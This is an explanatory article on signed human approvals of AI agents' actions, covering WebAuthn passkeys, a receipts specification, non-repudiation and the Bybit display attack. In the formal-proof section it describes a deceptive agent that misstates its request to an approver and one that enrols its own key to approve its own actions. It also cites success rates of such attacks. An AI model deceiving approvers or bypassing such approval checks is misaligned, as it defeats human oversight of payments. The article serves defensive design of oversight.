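# Signed human approvals of AI actions: what the signature proves when the approver's key may be compromised

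## How a person's approval of an AI agent's action becomes a signature

A signed human approval is a digital signature by which a named person permits an AI agent to take one particular action. The person signs with a secret key on their own phone, laptop or security key, and the action should not run without that signature. Companies are turning to such approvals because AI agents, programs built on language models that operate other software, now often have the access rights to release payments, change a supplier's bank details or delete data. Most agent actions need no human involvement, so a policy requires approval only for exceptions, such as transfers above a threshold or a first payment to a new counterparty.

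The initiator is the agent that proposes the action, and the approver is the person whose signature the policy requires. An operator runs the approval service, passes requests along and keeps the records. The executor, such as a payment system, carries out the action and should check the approval first. A relying party is anyone who acts on the signature or judges it later, such as the executor, an auditor or a court.

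*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes the whole procedure, down to the individual data fields. The wire transfer described below comes from that specification.

### Why a recorded click is not enough

In a typical approval tool, the approver logs in and clicks a button, and the tool adds a row to its database. Schrock objects that the operator controls this database and can change it. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can add an approval that nobody gave or alter the amount on a real one, and an outsider reading the row later may have no way to tell. If an approver denies having clicked, even an honest operator can offer only its own records, which are the records in dispute.

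A secure login establishes who opened a session and what that session may do, but it does not check the individual actions taken within it. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and persuades an employee to change the account that a payment goes to. A secure login does little to prevent this because both the employee and the session are genuine. Agents add to the problem because they commonly use the credentials of the person who runs them, so a service cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the person's (Ganesan, 2026, *Agent Authenticator*).

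The approver makes a digital signature with a private key that the operator does not have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature years later without asking the operator, even if the operator has shut down or is the opposing party in a dispute. Some cryptographic records, including some audit logs, instead rely on a secret that the writer and checker share, so anyone who can check an entry can also forge one. Schrock bars shared secrets from any check that a third party has to make. If the operator keeps the approver's key and signs on the approver's behalf, the signature proves little more than a click would. The specification allows this only as a legacy arrangement, and relying parties should treat the result as the operator's assertion.

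### Keys, hashes and passkeys

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. It should be infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash. SHA-256, the function that Schrock prescribes, produces a 256-bit hash, and changing one digit in an amount produces a completely different one. Software signs data by combining the private key with the data's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that this private key signed exactly this data.

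An authenticator is the hardware or software that holds the private key and signs with it. A platform authenticator is built into a phone or laptop, while a security key, such as a YubiKey, is a separate device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey is a key pair that an authenticator creates for one website or service, usually to replace a password. Some passkeys synchronise across a user's devices. Schrock recommends that approvers use a device-bound key, which should never leave the device that created it.

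WebAuthn, the web standard for passkeys, defines how a website asks for a signature. At login, the site sends a random number called the challenge. The authenticator signs the challenge together with its own data, including a counter and two flags. One flag records user presence, typically a touch, and the other records user verification, the authenticator's check of a fingerprint, face, PIN or passcode. The browser supplies the site's address, so, as Ganesan explains, a passkey for one site does not work on a lookalike.

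An organisation connects a key to a person only at enrolment, when it enters the approver's public key in an approver registry, a signed list of which key belongs to whom and for what period. Schrock calls this registry the Approver Directory.

When a person logs in with a passkey, their phone signs a random challenge from the service. If the service instead sends a hash of the proposed action and its conditions, the same passkey on the same unmodified phone signs the approval.

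### One approval, from proposal to payment

At 17:21:04 on 9 June 2026 (all times are UTC), an agent named agent-recon-7 proposes to release a wire transfer of $2,400,000 from a company's treasury system. The company requires two approvers for wires over $100,000, and Jordan Chen is one of them.

The proposal is a short record in JSON, a common text format for data. It contains the action type, wire number, amount, currency, beneficiary's account, agent's identifier, policy version and time. The account number can appear as a salted hash, which is a hash of the number mixed with extra data. Readers of the record then cannot easily recover the number, but the payment system has it and can recompute the hash to check that they match.

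Two programs can write the same JSON record with different spacing or field order, which would produce different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme prevents this by setting one exact form for the record before it is hashed. Software must also reject a record that contains the same field twice. Otherwise, if a record had two amounts, Chen's screen could show one while the bank received the other. The hash of the finished record is the action hash.

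One second later, at 17:21:05, the operator builds a second record for each approver, the Authorization Context. It contains the action hash and the conditions of the approval:

- a hash of the exact policy version;
- the payment system that is to accept the approval;
- the approver's identifier, and the number of approvals required;
- an expiry time, here 17:36:05, fifteen minutes after issue;
- a random value unique to this approver's copy, so that an old signature cannot answer a new request;
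- a random value common to both approvers' copies and new for every attempt.

The last item stops anyone from combining Chen's signature from one attempt with the second approver's signature from another. The payment system, or another component it independently trusts, must issue this item, and the operator must not choose it.

Software then hashes the context, and this second hash goes into the WebAuthn challenge. Leaving out the formatting step, the chain looks like this:

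$$h_{\text{action}} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{action})$$

$$h_{\text{context}} = \text{SHA-256}(\text{context containing } h_{\text{action}})$$

$$\text{signature} = \text{Sign}_{\text{private key}}\big(\text{authenticator data} \,\|\, \text{SHA-256}(\text{client data containing } h_{\text{context}})\big)$$

The client data are the browser's record of the challenge and the site's address. The double bar means the two pieces are joined end to end. Changing the amount by a cent changes the action hash, and therefore the context hash and the challenge, so the old signature no longer verifies.

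Chen's phone now displays the wire transfer. The signing app must build this display from the same record that was hashed, never from a separate description. The signature alone cannot prove what the screen showed. The agent may add its reason for asking, in at most 280 characters. The app must label that text as the agent's unverified claim, because an attacker may have shaped it by planting instructions in something the agent read. At 17:24:40 the phone's user verification succeeds and Chen's key produces the signature. A refusal would also have produced a signed record.

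The context includes the time of the request, 17:21:05, so Chen's signature covers it. The signature does not cover the signing time, 17:24:40, which is in a separate field next to the signature.

The second approver goes through the same steps with a separate context. Schrock's example doesn't give this person's name or signing time. The payment system must refuse to release the wire unless it has both signatures.

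Before paying, the executor recomputes the hashes and checks each signature against the public key in the registry. It confirms that the user-verification flag is set, that the two approvers are different people in the registry, and that neither is the initiator. It also compares the policy and the intended recipient system with its own settings, and the expiry time with its own clock. Schrock allows three results: the approval satisfies the requirements, the executor refuses it, or the result is indeterminate. A result is indeterminate when something necessary, such as a current list of revoked keys, is unavailable, and it does not count as a pass.

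The executor then marks the approval as used, in a single database operation that either completes fully or has no effect, and releases the wire, at 17:25:02 in the example. A second attempt to use the same approval fails if it is checked against the same database, but two payment systems with separate databases could each accept the approval once.

Afterwards the operator assembles the receipt, the stored record of the approval. It holds the action, both contexts and signatures, proof that the keys were in the registry, and proof that the receipt is in a log. The log is a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs up to a single root, so a short list of hashes can prove that an entry is in the log. Proving that this receipt is among the sample log's 90,210 entries takes at most 17 hashes. An auditor can run all these checks offline with trusted copies of the log's public key and the registry's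 root.

The signature can block a payment only if a system checks it before the money moves. In the strongest deployments Schrock describes, the payment system itself checks the signature. In others, a separate layer between the agent and the payment system checks it, but an operator who controls the code can bypass that layer. In the weakest, actions run regardless and the receipts serve only for audit. The example assumes the strongest arrangement.

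### The missing phone

The specification's example ends with the payment, and what follows is invented. At 17:30 Chen cannot find the phone. Chen last saw it at 14:00 and, when told about the wire transfer, denies having signed anything.

| Time (UTC), 9 June 2026 | Event | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Chen last sees the phone | invented |
| 17:21:04 | The agent proposes the wire of $2,400,000 | specification |
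| 17:21:05 | The operator issues the requests to the approvers | specification |
| 17:24:40 | Chen's key signs | specification |
| 17:25:02 | The executor commits the wire | specification |
| 17:30 | Chen finds the phone missing and denies signing | invented |
| 17:36:05 | The requests would have expired | specification |

Every check in the previous section still succeeds. The key was in the registry, the signature is valid for the wire transfer, and the user verification flag is set. But someone else may have had the phone for up to three and a half hours, and the signature was made near the end of that period, 5 minutes and 20 seconds before Chen noticed. Chen may be telling the truth, or may have approved the payment and be making an excuse now that it looks like a mistake. The company wants to know whether the approval binds Chen, and the bank wants to know whether it binds the company.

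### Who is building such systems

Several groups published designs or products in 2026, and they differ in what exactly the person signs.

Schrock's specification is an Internet-Draft, one author's work in progress posted on the site of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an adopted standard. Schrock labelled version 11 "Standards Track", but the IETF's status page listed it as an individual document with no intended publication status. Version 12, which Schrock dated 16 August 2026, followed a week later, and a newer version may replace it at any time. The software is also new. Schrock reports three reference verifiers that share one repository, and one separately written verifier that passed 164 test cases in July, before the current, larger test set existed.

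Other authors have submitted related drafts, which *Authorization Evidence Chains* (Schrock, 2026) describes as a "growing family". In *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026), the user signs the limits of the agent's authority and a time window before the agent starts work. Such a signature would show that Chen had let the agent handle payments within certain bounds, but not that Chen had approved this wire. *Permit Receipts for Permit-Before-Commit Authorization of AI-Agent and Workload External Effects* (Lee, 2026) focuses on the executor's side and on what a verifier must evaluate before an action takes effect.

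Agent Authenticator, a November 2026 design by Ganesan, combines the two levels. A person signs a mandate that limits what the agent may do, and for listed high-risk actions also signs a hash of the individual request. The agent's signed request carries the human signature, so the service receives both at once. Ganesan has not yet built a full implementation.

Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, works with IBM and the identity company Auth0 on a commercial product for approving AI agents' actions. Kaul, of IBM Consulting, describes the flow in a post written jointly with Yubico. IBM's software decides whether a proposed action needs a human, Auth0 sends the approver a message such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X", and for high-risk actions the approver taps a YubiKey. Kaul promises "non-repudiation", meaning that the approver cannot credibly deny the approval later, but does not explain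 whether the YubiKey signs the details of the transfer. A tap also shows only that someone is present, which is weaker evidence than a PIN or fingerprint check. Schrock is more careful about non-repudiation and puts legal non-repudiation out of scope.

Yubico has since released YubiKey 5.8, firmware aimed more directly at signing. It came out on 21 July, according to a news article on the site of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group that promotes passkeys. Yubico's announcement describes preview support for a WebAuthn signing extension, which lets developers request a digital signature from the key through the same interface they use for logins. Yubico's *Beyond the login* suggests changes to production databases as one use.

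iProov, a face-biometrics company, published the Human Approval and Presence Specification (HAPS) in September. As McConvey (2026), in *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, describes it, HAPS binds to the action a provider's assertion that a human was present and approved. A relying party would then depend on the provider's honesty and security, in a way that Schrock's use of the approver's own key tries to avoid. The specification is experimental and open source, with a partial reference implementation, according to Gadgets Magazine's *iProov publishes HAPS framework for human approval of AI agent actions* (2026). On 22 October iProov (2026) launched what it calls the first service to comply with it. That same week Burt (2026), in *Biometrics bridge human authorization and AI agent activity*, reported related products from Token, which uses fingerprints,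 and from Proof, which offers signed authorisations.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a separate scheme for payments that agents make. Schrock leaves a place in the signed context where an approval could refer to an authorisation from another system such as AP2, but does not define the link.

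## What a valid signature proves

The signature passes every check, but Chen denies making it. To conclude from the signature that Chen approved the wire transfer, Chen's company and its bank have to accept five claims, each building on the one before.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| This key signed this hash | Mathematics |
| The key was in Chen's device | The approver registry, and hardware that should keep the key from leaving |
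| Chen operated the device | The fingerprint, face or PIN check, and Chen's care with the phone and the PIN |
| Chen saw this wire transfer | The software that drew the screen |
| Chen meant to approve it | Chen's attention, understanding and freedom to refuse |

Anyone can settle the claim in the top row by computation. The rest depend on administrators, manufacturers, programmers and Chen.

### From the key to the decision

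A verifier has to assume that nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key. Because the phone signs a hash of the record, the verifier also has to assume that nobody can find two different records with the same hash. With SHA-256, finding two such records by trial and error would take about 2^128 attempts. If both assumptions hold, Chen's key signed the record that contains the $2,400,000, and a verifier ten years from now will reach the same result.

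But the computation is the same whoever starts it, so a thief using Chen's key would have produced an equally valid signature. Maurer (2003), in *Intrinsic Limitations of Digital Signatures and How to Cope*, argues that a digital signature has no link to any event in the real world, even with a time stamp. Nobody can tell from a string of bits "when, where, how, and by whom" it was created.

The bank relies on the registry and the phone's hardware to establish that the key is in Chen's device. The registry links the public key to an identifier, which is ep:approver:jchen-controller in the specification's example. Schrock leaves it to whoever runs the registry to prove that this identifier belongs to the human Jordan Chen. A verifier can confirm that the entry is in the signed registry, but not that the right person was enrolled. At enrolment, the phone's authenticator can also supply an attestation,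 a signed statement about the kind of device that holds the key, which can be traced to the manufacturer. Schrock recommends that organisations keep the attestation but doesn't require them to.

The user-verification flag is the evidence that Chen operated the phone. The authenticator signs this flag together with the challenge, so nobody can switch it on afterwards. But the flag is a single bit that shows only that the phone's own check succeeded. It does not identify the finger or face used, and anyone who knows the PIN can pass a PIN check.

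The signature gives even less information about what Chen saw. A passkey authenticator signs the challenge without displaying it, so other software has to show the approver the payment details, on a page or in an app. If that software shows a different payment from the one being signed, the authenticator cannot detect the mismatch.

Chen may also have seen the right payment and approved it without meaning to. People mistake one invoice for another, or tap from habit. Schrock says that when requests are frequent, human approval usually fails through rubber-stamping, and suggests reserving signatures for rare, dangerous actions and tracking how often approvers refuse and how long they take. An approval three seconds after the request would suggest that nobody had read it. In the example, 3 minutes and 35 seconds pass between the request and the recorded signing time, which is long enough to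 read a payment instruction. However, that figure depends on a time that Chen's signature does not cover, and a thief could take just as long to sign. An approver who signs under threat also produces an ordinary signature.

A receipt passes the same checks whether Chen considered the approval carefully, tapped carelessly, or was misled by the screen. It also passes them if the approval came from a thief with the PIN or a colleague who borrowed the phone. A relying party that accepts the receipt as Chen's considered decision is therefore using something other than the signature to rule out the other possibilities.

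### Two meanings of non-repudiation

Vendors often call this whole chain "non-repudiation". According to *The Myth of Non-Repudiation* (2012), an article on the Canadian legal website Slaw, some engineers and marketing staff use the word to mean that the apparent signer cannot deny having signed. Lawyers have objected to this use for decades.

In law, a person can always deny a signature. McCullagh and Caelli explain in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment* (2000) that the person may call it a forgery, or may accept that it is genuine but argue that someone obtained it improperly. A court then weighs the evidence and may reject the denial. Legal systems differ on who has to prove what.

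McCullagh and Caelli contrast this with two technical definitions. The weaker one is a service that proves the integrity and origin of data in a way any third party can verify at any time, and the stronger one is an authentication that nobody can later refute. They reject the stronger definition because it ignores the theft or misuse of private keys. The technical community had given non-repudiation its own bit in the standard format for digital certificates, the files that link a public key to a name. McCullagh and Caelli find it hard to accept that setting one bit could settle who had signed.

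They compare this with paper, where the traditional protection against a false denial is a witness, an independent adult who watches the person sign. Certificates and registries are used later, when somebody checks the signature, and contain no observation of the signing. The closest thing to a witness in Chen's case is the phone, which checked a fingerprint, face or PIN and recorded in one bit that the check passed. If someone else was holding the phone, that record is poor evidence of who it was.

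The international standard on non-repudiation, ISO/IEC 13888, makes narrower claims than the vendors do. The 2009 edition describes the goal of a non-repudiation service as producing, keeping and verifying evidence to resolve disputes about whether an event occurred (ISO/IEC, 2009). The current edition covers how to generate, transfer, store, retrieve and verify evidence, but not how to arbitrate disputes (ISO/IEC, 2020). A company that follows the standard will therefore have evidence to use in a dispute with Chen, but the standard contains no rule for deciding who wins.

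Two narrower terms avoid the confusion. Key-level non-repudiation is proof to a third party that a particular enrolled key signed particular data. Consent-level non-repudiation goes further and proves that the named person saw and approved that action. Chen's bank has key-level non-repudiation, but to hold Chen to the payment it needs either consent-level non-repudiation or a legal rule that makes it unnecessary.

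To bring the two closer, Maurer proposed that the user sign both the document and a recording of a deliberate act, such as speaking a sentence of agreement aloud or appearing on video. A user who denies a signature may not know whether the computation that produced it took place, but they would know whether they had spoken the recorded words. In 2003 a convincing imitation of someone's voice was hard to make, but software can now produce one from a short sample. A thief with the key could sign the imitation too, so a recording would help only if the relying party could also trust the device that captured it.

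### How the receipts specification narrowed its claims

Schrock's specification moved from the broad meaning of non-repudiation towards the narrow one within about two months. The approver's phone does essentially the same thing in both versions, and only Schrock's account of what this proves has changed.

| Subject | Version 02, June 2026 | Version 12, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed refusals | "equally non-repudiable" | Attributable and tamper-evident, with legal non-repudiation out of scope |
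| What the receipt ties to the action | A named, accountable human | An enrolled approver key |
| What the approver's signature shows | Approval of whatever the screen displayed | Approval of the signed context, but not what the screen displayed |
| How long anyone can verify the receipt | "forever" | As long as its algorithms and trusted keys remain acceptable, or someone renews them |

The word "equally" in the June version implied that signed approvals were also non-repudiable. That version also referred to "EP's non-repudiation property" (EP is the EMILIA Protocol, Schrock's name for the whole scheme). The corresponding passage in the August version uses "public-verifiability property" instead. Schrock lists the removal of the legal language among the changes in version 07.

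The change concerning the display came later, in version 10. The receipt holds the action that the key signed, which an auditor can compare with the action that ran, but it holds no picture of the screen. Schrock was therefore wrong to write in June that any difference between what the screen showed and what the system executed would be detectable afterwards "with proof rather than testimony". Schrock credits Arun Thallapelly, who is working on a related specification, with pointing out that nobody can check afterwards whether an app displayed the action faithfully unless the evidence includes what it displayed.

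### A formal proof and its three assumptions

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) identifies which assumptions each level of non-repudiation needs. It describes Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway between an AI agent and the services it uses. When the agent requests a risky action, the gateway converts the request into a standard record and sends the user's phone a card built from that record. A passkey on the phone signs a hash of the record, and the gateway then executes the stored record, ignoring any new version from the agent. The design is similar enough to Schrock's for the results to be useful here.

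The researchers modelled ASU in Tamarin, a program that tries to prove security properties of a protocol and can produce an attack when a property fails. The attacker is the agent, which chooses every request and every word of explanation, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns to it, and can send the gateway any message. The researchers assumed that the cryptography is unbreakable and set no limit on the number of sessions. Tamarin checked 53 statements across seven models in about three minutes, and each came out as the researchers expected, including the ones they expected to fail.

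Their proofs rely on up to three hypotheses:

- **H1, the person decides from the trusted card.** The approver reads the fields that the gateway produced and does not go by the agent's explanation.
- **H2, enrolment is closed.** Only the holder of the device can enrol an approver's first key.
- **H3, the displaying page is honest.** The page that asks for the signature shows the card that matches the data it passes to the authenticator.

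Suppose a judge has nothing but the approver's public key, and accepts a signature on a certain action under a certain approval number. Leaving out the terms for standing permissions, the two results are:

$$\text{judge accepts} \;\wedge\; H2 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the approver's authenticator signed exactly this data}$$

$$\text{judge accepts} \;\wedge\; H1 \wedge H2 \wedge H3 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the person approved this action}$$

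The top line is key-level non-repudiation, and it holds even if the displaying page is hostile. The bottom line is consent-level non-repudiation.

Kodathala and colleagues then removed one hypothesis at a time and used Tamarin to look for attacks. Without H1, the agent can write "send 5 to alice" as the explanation for an action that pays 500 to an attacker. The key-level result still holds because the signature covers the payment of 500, but the person who approved it believed they were sending 5 to alice.

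Without H3, the page shows one card and obtains a signature on another. Again the key-level result survives, and the consent-level result fails.

Dropping H2 does more damage because even the key-level result fails. The agent can enrol its own key under the name of an approver who has not yet enrolled one, then approve its own requests. The judge then holds a public key that never belonged to the approver's device. An organisation that enrols keys carelessly therefore loses both kinds of proof.

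Chen's case differs from all of these. The researchers assume that the user's phone and its authenticator are trustworthy, and they exclude compromise of the phone from their scope. Their model contains no step in which a stranger picks up the phone and passes its check, so Tamarin could not have found that attack. Besides the three hypotheses, the consent-level proof therefore needs the condition that only the approver can make the phone sign.

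If somebody took Chen's phone and used it, the key-level conclusion that Chen's authenticator signed exactly this data would still be true, but it would not help Chen, who does not dispute it. If somebody copied the key out of the phone and signed on another machine, even that conclusion would be false. The receipt would pass the same checks in either case. A company that cites this proof against Chen would be assuming the point in dispute.

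### Why a shared-key code fails

The same paper shows precisely what a signature adds to a cheaper alternative. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that software computes from a message and a secret key. To check the tag, the recipient computes it again with the same key and compares the two:

$$\text{tag} = \text{MAC}_{k}(\text{message})$$

Suppose only Chen's phone and the operator's server have the shared key *k*. When a tag arrives on the wire transfer, the operator can be confident that the phone made it, because the operator knows that it did not make the tag itself. A judge does not know that, and either party could have computed the same tag. If the judge had a copy of the key, the judge could recompute the tag and check that it matches, but this would not show which party made it.

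With a signature, the operator's server holds only Chen's public key, so it cannot have produced a valid approval from the data it holds.

When Kodathala and colleagues replaced the passkey in their model with a shared-key code, Tamarin still proved that the system executed only what the person had approved, that each approval worked once, and that the agent could not approve its own requests. Only non-repudiation failed, which makes the weakness easy to overlook. A company could run such a system for years without an incident and discover the problem only when it and an approver gave different accounts of a payment. Kodathala's earlier gateway, aiAuthZ, issued shared-key receipts and offered no proof to third parties.

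Shared keys can provide evidence in some arrangements. ANSI's *Non-Repudiation* notes that the ISO/IEC 13888 series covers techniques with shared keys as well as key pairs. But a shared-key tag generally counts as evidence in a dispute only if a third party that both sides trust holds the secret and vouches for the tag. Chen and the operator would then be relying on that party's honesty and security, when the purpose of an approver-held key is to avoid relying on anyone's.

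Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks for building and running AI agents, including the OpenAI Agents SDK, LangGraph and Google ADK. By their reading, none produces an approval record that a third party could verify. The frameworks that have approvals generally store them as unsigned values, much like the database row that Schrock's argument starts from.

### When the screen shows a different transaction

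On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes it as the largest cryptocurrency theft ever recorded. The money was in a cold wallet, kept offline for safety, and at least three people had to sign before any of it could move.

According to an interim investigation reported in The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*, the signers believed they were approving a routine transfer to another of Bybit's wallets. The attackers had altered what the wallet software displayed, so the signers' screens showed a legitimate transaction with the intended destination while the hardware devices that held their keys received different data. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* records that the attackers obtained three valid signatures.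 They used these to take control of the wallet and empty it.

Authorised people signed on their own devices, and the signatures were mathematically sound, so no one had to steal a signing key. Of the five claims in the table at the start of this section, the top three were true for every signer, but the claim that the signer saw this transaction was false for all of them. Requiring three signers did not help because all three relied on the same software to show them what they were signing.

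The same thing could happen to Chen. If the approval app had shown a $24,000 payment to a familiar supplier, Chen might well have approved it, and the key would have signed the $2,400,000 wire. The second approver, using the same app, would probably have done the same. Chen could truthfully say "I never approved that" even if no phone had gone missing.

Schrock considers this the gravest risk in the protocol. Building the display from the exact record that was hashed, as the specification requires, protects the approver when an honest app receives a false description, but not when someone has tampered with the app. For high-value payments, Schrock therefore adds two requirements. The organisation must fix the display template as part of its policy, so that the policy hash in the signed context covers the template. Above a further threshold that the organisation sets, the amount and the beneficiary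 must also appear on a second surface that the operator did not write, such as a message from the payment system through a separate channel. Of the specification's measures, this second surface comes closest to providing the independent view of the transaction that Bybit's signers lacked.

An organisation can also require evidence about the display. The signed context can include a hash of what the app was supposed to show, and a verifier can recompute that hash and refuse the approval if it differs or is missing. According to Schrock, this establishes only that trusted evidence connects certain display data to the action. It does not prove that the screen showed those data or that a person understood them.

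Kodathala and colleagues found less dramatic display problems when they tested existing tools. They sent two payments, 10 to one account and 10,000 to another, through the form prompt of the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard that connects agents to outside tools. The two requests that reached the user's software were identical, and both payments went through after the user side accepted. In the sample approval card of the Agent Payments Protocol, two different payees could look the same, although the signed record distinguished them.

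The researchers also measured how much an accurate display helps. They replayed 609 combinations of a legitimate task and an attack, in which the agent described the attack as the task the user had asked for. The approver was a program that compared what it saw with the task. When the agent wrote the card, 54% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 3% when the gateway built the card from the actual request. Another simulated approver believed the agent's explanation whenever one was visible. For that approver, the rate stayed at 54% even with the gateway's card, and fell to 5% when the researchers also removed the explanation. These results suggest leaving out the agent's explanation, which is optional in Schrock's design, if approvers tend to believe it.

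The results were similar when fifteen current language models acted as approvers. They refused 30% of the attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by placeholder text, that rate would have been about 2%.

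No human took part in any of these tests, so the percentages don't show how often Chen would catch a false payment. The tests also didn't involve tampering with the trusted display, so they apply to an agent that lies about its request but provide little evidence about a failure like Bybit's, in which the supposedly reliable screen had been altered.

### What a denial does to the odds

A company that runs signed approvals will find that almost all of its signatures are genuine, but this doesn't mean that a disputed one almost certainly is. A calculation with invented numbers shows why.

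Suppose a company collects 100,000 approvals. Thieves make 2 of them with stolen keys, and both key owners notice and deny making them. The other 99,998 are genuine, but in 5 of those cases the approver regrets the decision and falsely denies approving.

| | Denied | Not denied | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 5 | 99,993 | 99,998 |
| Made with a stolen key | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 7 | 99,993 | 100,000 |

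Of all the signatures, 99.998% are genuine. Of the seven that anyone disputes, five are genuine:

$$P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{denied}) = \frac{5}{5+2} \approx 71\%$$

The odds that a given signature is genuine are 49,999 to 1 before the denial and 5 to 2 after it. They fall by a factor of about 20,000 because, in this example, victims of theft always deny signing and people who really signed almost never do. The bank would be wrong about two of the seven people if it rejected every denial, and about five if it accepted every one.

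The share of disputed signatures that are genuine depends only on the ratio of false denials to thefts, not on the total number of approvals. A million approvals with the same seven disputes would still give 71%, although the share of all signatures that are genuine would rise to 99.9998%. If there were one false denial instead of five, one in three disputed signatures would be genuine, and if there were one theft instead of two, five in six would be. No company knows either number exactly, since it learns of a false denial only if it can expose one.

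Checking the signatures again cannot improve these odds, because all seven pass. The example also leaves out approvers whose screens misled them. If three more people denied payments for that reason, there would be ten disputes. The approver would have signed in eight of them but agreed to the payment in only five. That gap is the difference between the key-level and the consent-level claim.

To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs evidence that is more common in one group than in the other. Suppose both victims of theft can show that they did not have their phone at the time, and one of the five people who falsely deny signing can make it look that way. Only one of these three signatures is genuine, so the probability that a signature is genuine falls from 71% to 33% for people with such evidence. Chen is not yet in this group, because the only evidence that the phone was missing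 at 17:24:40 is Chen's own statement, which someone inventing an excuse would also make.

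## How devices protect an approver's key and how that protection fails

If Chen is telling the truth, someone else used Chen's key to sign at 17:24:40. How plausible that is depends on where the key was, what a person has to do before the phone signs, and whether anyone could have copied the key earlier.

### How secure hardware guards a key

Most recent phones, laptops and security keys keep private keys in a separate chip or in an isolated part of the processor. A security key often has a secure element, an iPhone has the Secure Enclave, and a Windows PC usually has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). NinjaLab, a French security laboratory, describes secure elements as small microcontrollers that generate, store and compute with secrets.

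When Chen enrols, the chip generates a random private key and computes the public key from it. Under W3C's *Web Authentication*, the current text of the WebAuthn standard, the chip returns only the public key. It either keeps the private key in its memory or encrypts it and gives the encrypted copy to the website, which cannot decrypt it. To get a signature, an app sends the chip a hash, and the chip signs it. The chip has no command that outputs the unencrypted private key. W3C expects that nobody will ever see the private key, not even its owner, so Chen could not have leaked it by accident.

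The authenticator signs an approval only after user verification, and W3C requires both steps to happen inside the authenticator's security boundary. Otherwise an ordinary app could report a successful check that never took place. The company receives only the result of the check, not the fingerprint or face data.

PINs are short, so the device has to limit guesses. W3C describes delays that grow exponentially with each wrong attempt, or a switch to another kind of check. If a device allows *n* different guesses at a random PIN of *d* digits, a thief's chance of success is

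$$P = \frac{n}{10^{d}}$$

Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit PIN and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a six-digit one. Thieves do somewhat better because many people choose birthdays or obvious sequences. The WebAuthn standard makes a limit on guesses optional, but phone makers set their own. *New Android Theft Protection Feature Updates* (Stanetsky, Ferracioli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has lengthened the lockouts after wrong guesses on phones with Android 16 or later.

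WebAuthn doesn't require special hardware. An authenticator can be an ordinary program or keep its keys on a server, so a valid WebAuthn signature doesn't prove that a chip protected the key.

### What the signed data report

For each approval, the authenticator adds at least 37 bytes of its own data to what the key signs, including a 32-byte hash of the site's domain name, one byte of flags and a four-byte counter.

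| Signed item | What it reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| User presence | Someone touched the device or interacted with it in another way | Who it was |
| User verification | The device's own check succeeded | Whether it was a fingerprint, face or PIN, and whose |
| Backup eligibility | Whether the key may be copied to other devices | Whether anyone has copied it |
| Backup state | Whether a backup exists now | Where the copies are and who can use them |
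| Signature counter | A number that should rise with each signature | Who made each signature |

In the flags byte, user presence adds 1, user verification 4, backup eligibility 8 and backup state 16. A verified approval gives 5 with a device-bound key and 29 with a backed-up synced passkey. With the device-bound key, the byte is 5 whether Chen used a fingerprint or a thief typed Chen's PIN.

W3C treats everyone who knows the PIN or has registered a fingerprint on the device as one user. The article about YubiKey 5.8 on the FIDO Alliance site makes the much stronger claim of proof that a "specific, physically present human" approved the action, but a touch sets only the presence flag.

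Anyone who holds a security key without a PIN can set one and then sign with the verification flag on. W3C therefore tells websites not to rely on the flag the first time it appears for a key, and recommends an additional check of equal strength before they begin relying on it. Schrock requires verification for approval keys, which should prevent the problem, but a company that reuses old login keys needs to check how people enrolled them.

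The authenticator sets the flags itself, so a program that imitates one can write 5 into the flags byte without checking anybody.

The authenticator sets the backup eligibility flag when it creates the key and must never change it. A verifier could use this flag to reject synced passkeys, but Schrock requires only the verification flag and doesn't mention the backup flags. The draft cites Level 2 of WebAuthn, from 2021, which didn't define them. Level 3 does. PPC Land reports that Level 3 became a W3C Recommendation on 25 August 2026, which is nine days after the date on Schrock's version 12. Because the receipt contains the authenticator data, a company can check backup eligibility itself, even on old receipts.

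The counter is there to help detect cloned keys. The service stores the last count it received, and should suspect a clone if

$$(c_{\text{new}} \neq 0 \;\text{ or }\; c_{\text{stored}} \neq 0) \;\text{ and }\; c_{\text{new}} \leq c_{\text{stored}}$$

Suppose Chen's last approval had the count 57, and someone then clones the key. The clone signs with 58 and the service accepts it. When Chen next approves something, the real device also sends 58, and the service raises a warning. The warning may come weeks after the clone's signature, and it does not show which signature came from the clone. W3C notes that a malfunction, or signatures processed out of order, can cause the same mismatch. Ganesan is stricter about agents' keys, and treats any count that fails to rise as a sign of cloning and a reason to revoke the key.

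If a thief uses the original phone, its counter rises normally and no warning appears. Many authenticators have no counter and always report zero. Synced passkeys generally report zero because several devices hold the same key without sharing a count. Even when the counter works, an auditor with a single receipt has no earlier count to compare it with.

### What attestation adds at enrolment

Attestation gives a company some reason to believe the flags. Usually, the manufacturer installs a separate attestation key in the device, with a certificate that traces back to the manufacturer. When the authenticator creates Chen's approval key, it uses the attestation key to sign the new public key and a 128-bit number that identifies the authenticator's model. The company can then look up how that model protects keys and whether it has passed a security certification.

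Devices of the same model often share an attestation key, because a unique one would let websites track users. The attestation then shows that the approval key is in some device of that model, but not that the device is Chen's. W3C also describes an attacker who tampers with the enrolment page and substitutes a key from their own genuine authenticator, which would have a valid attestation too.

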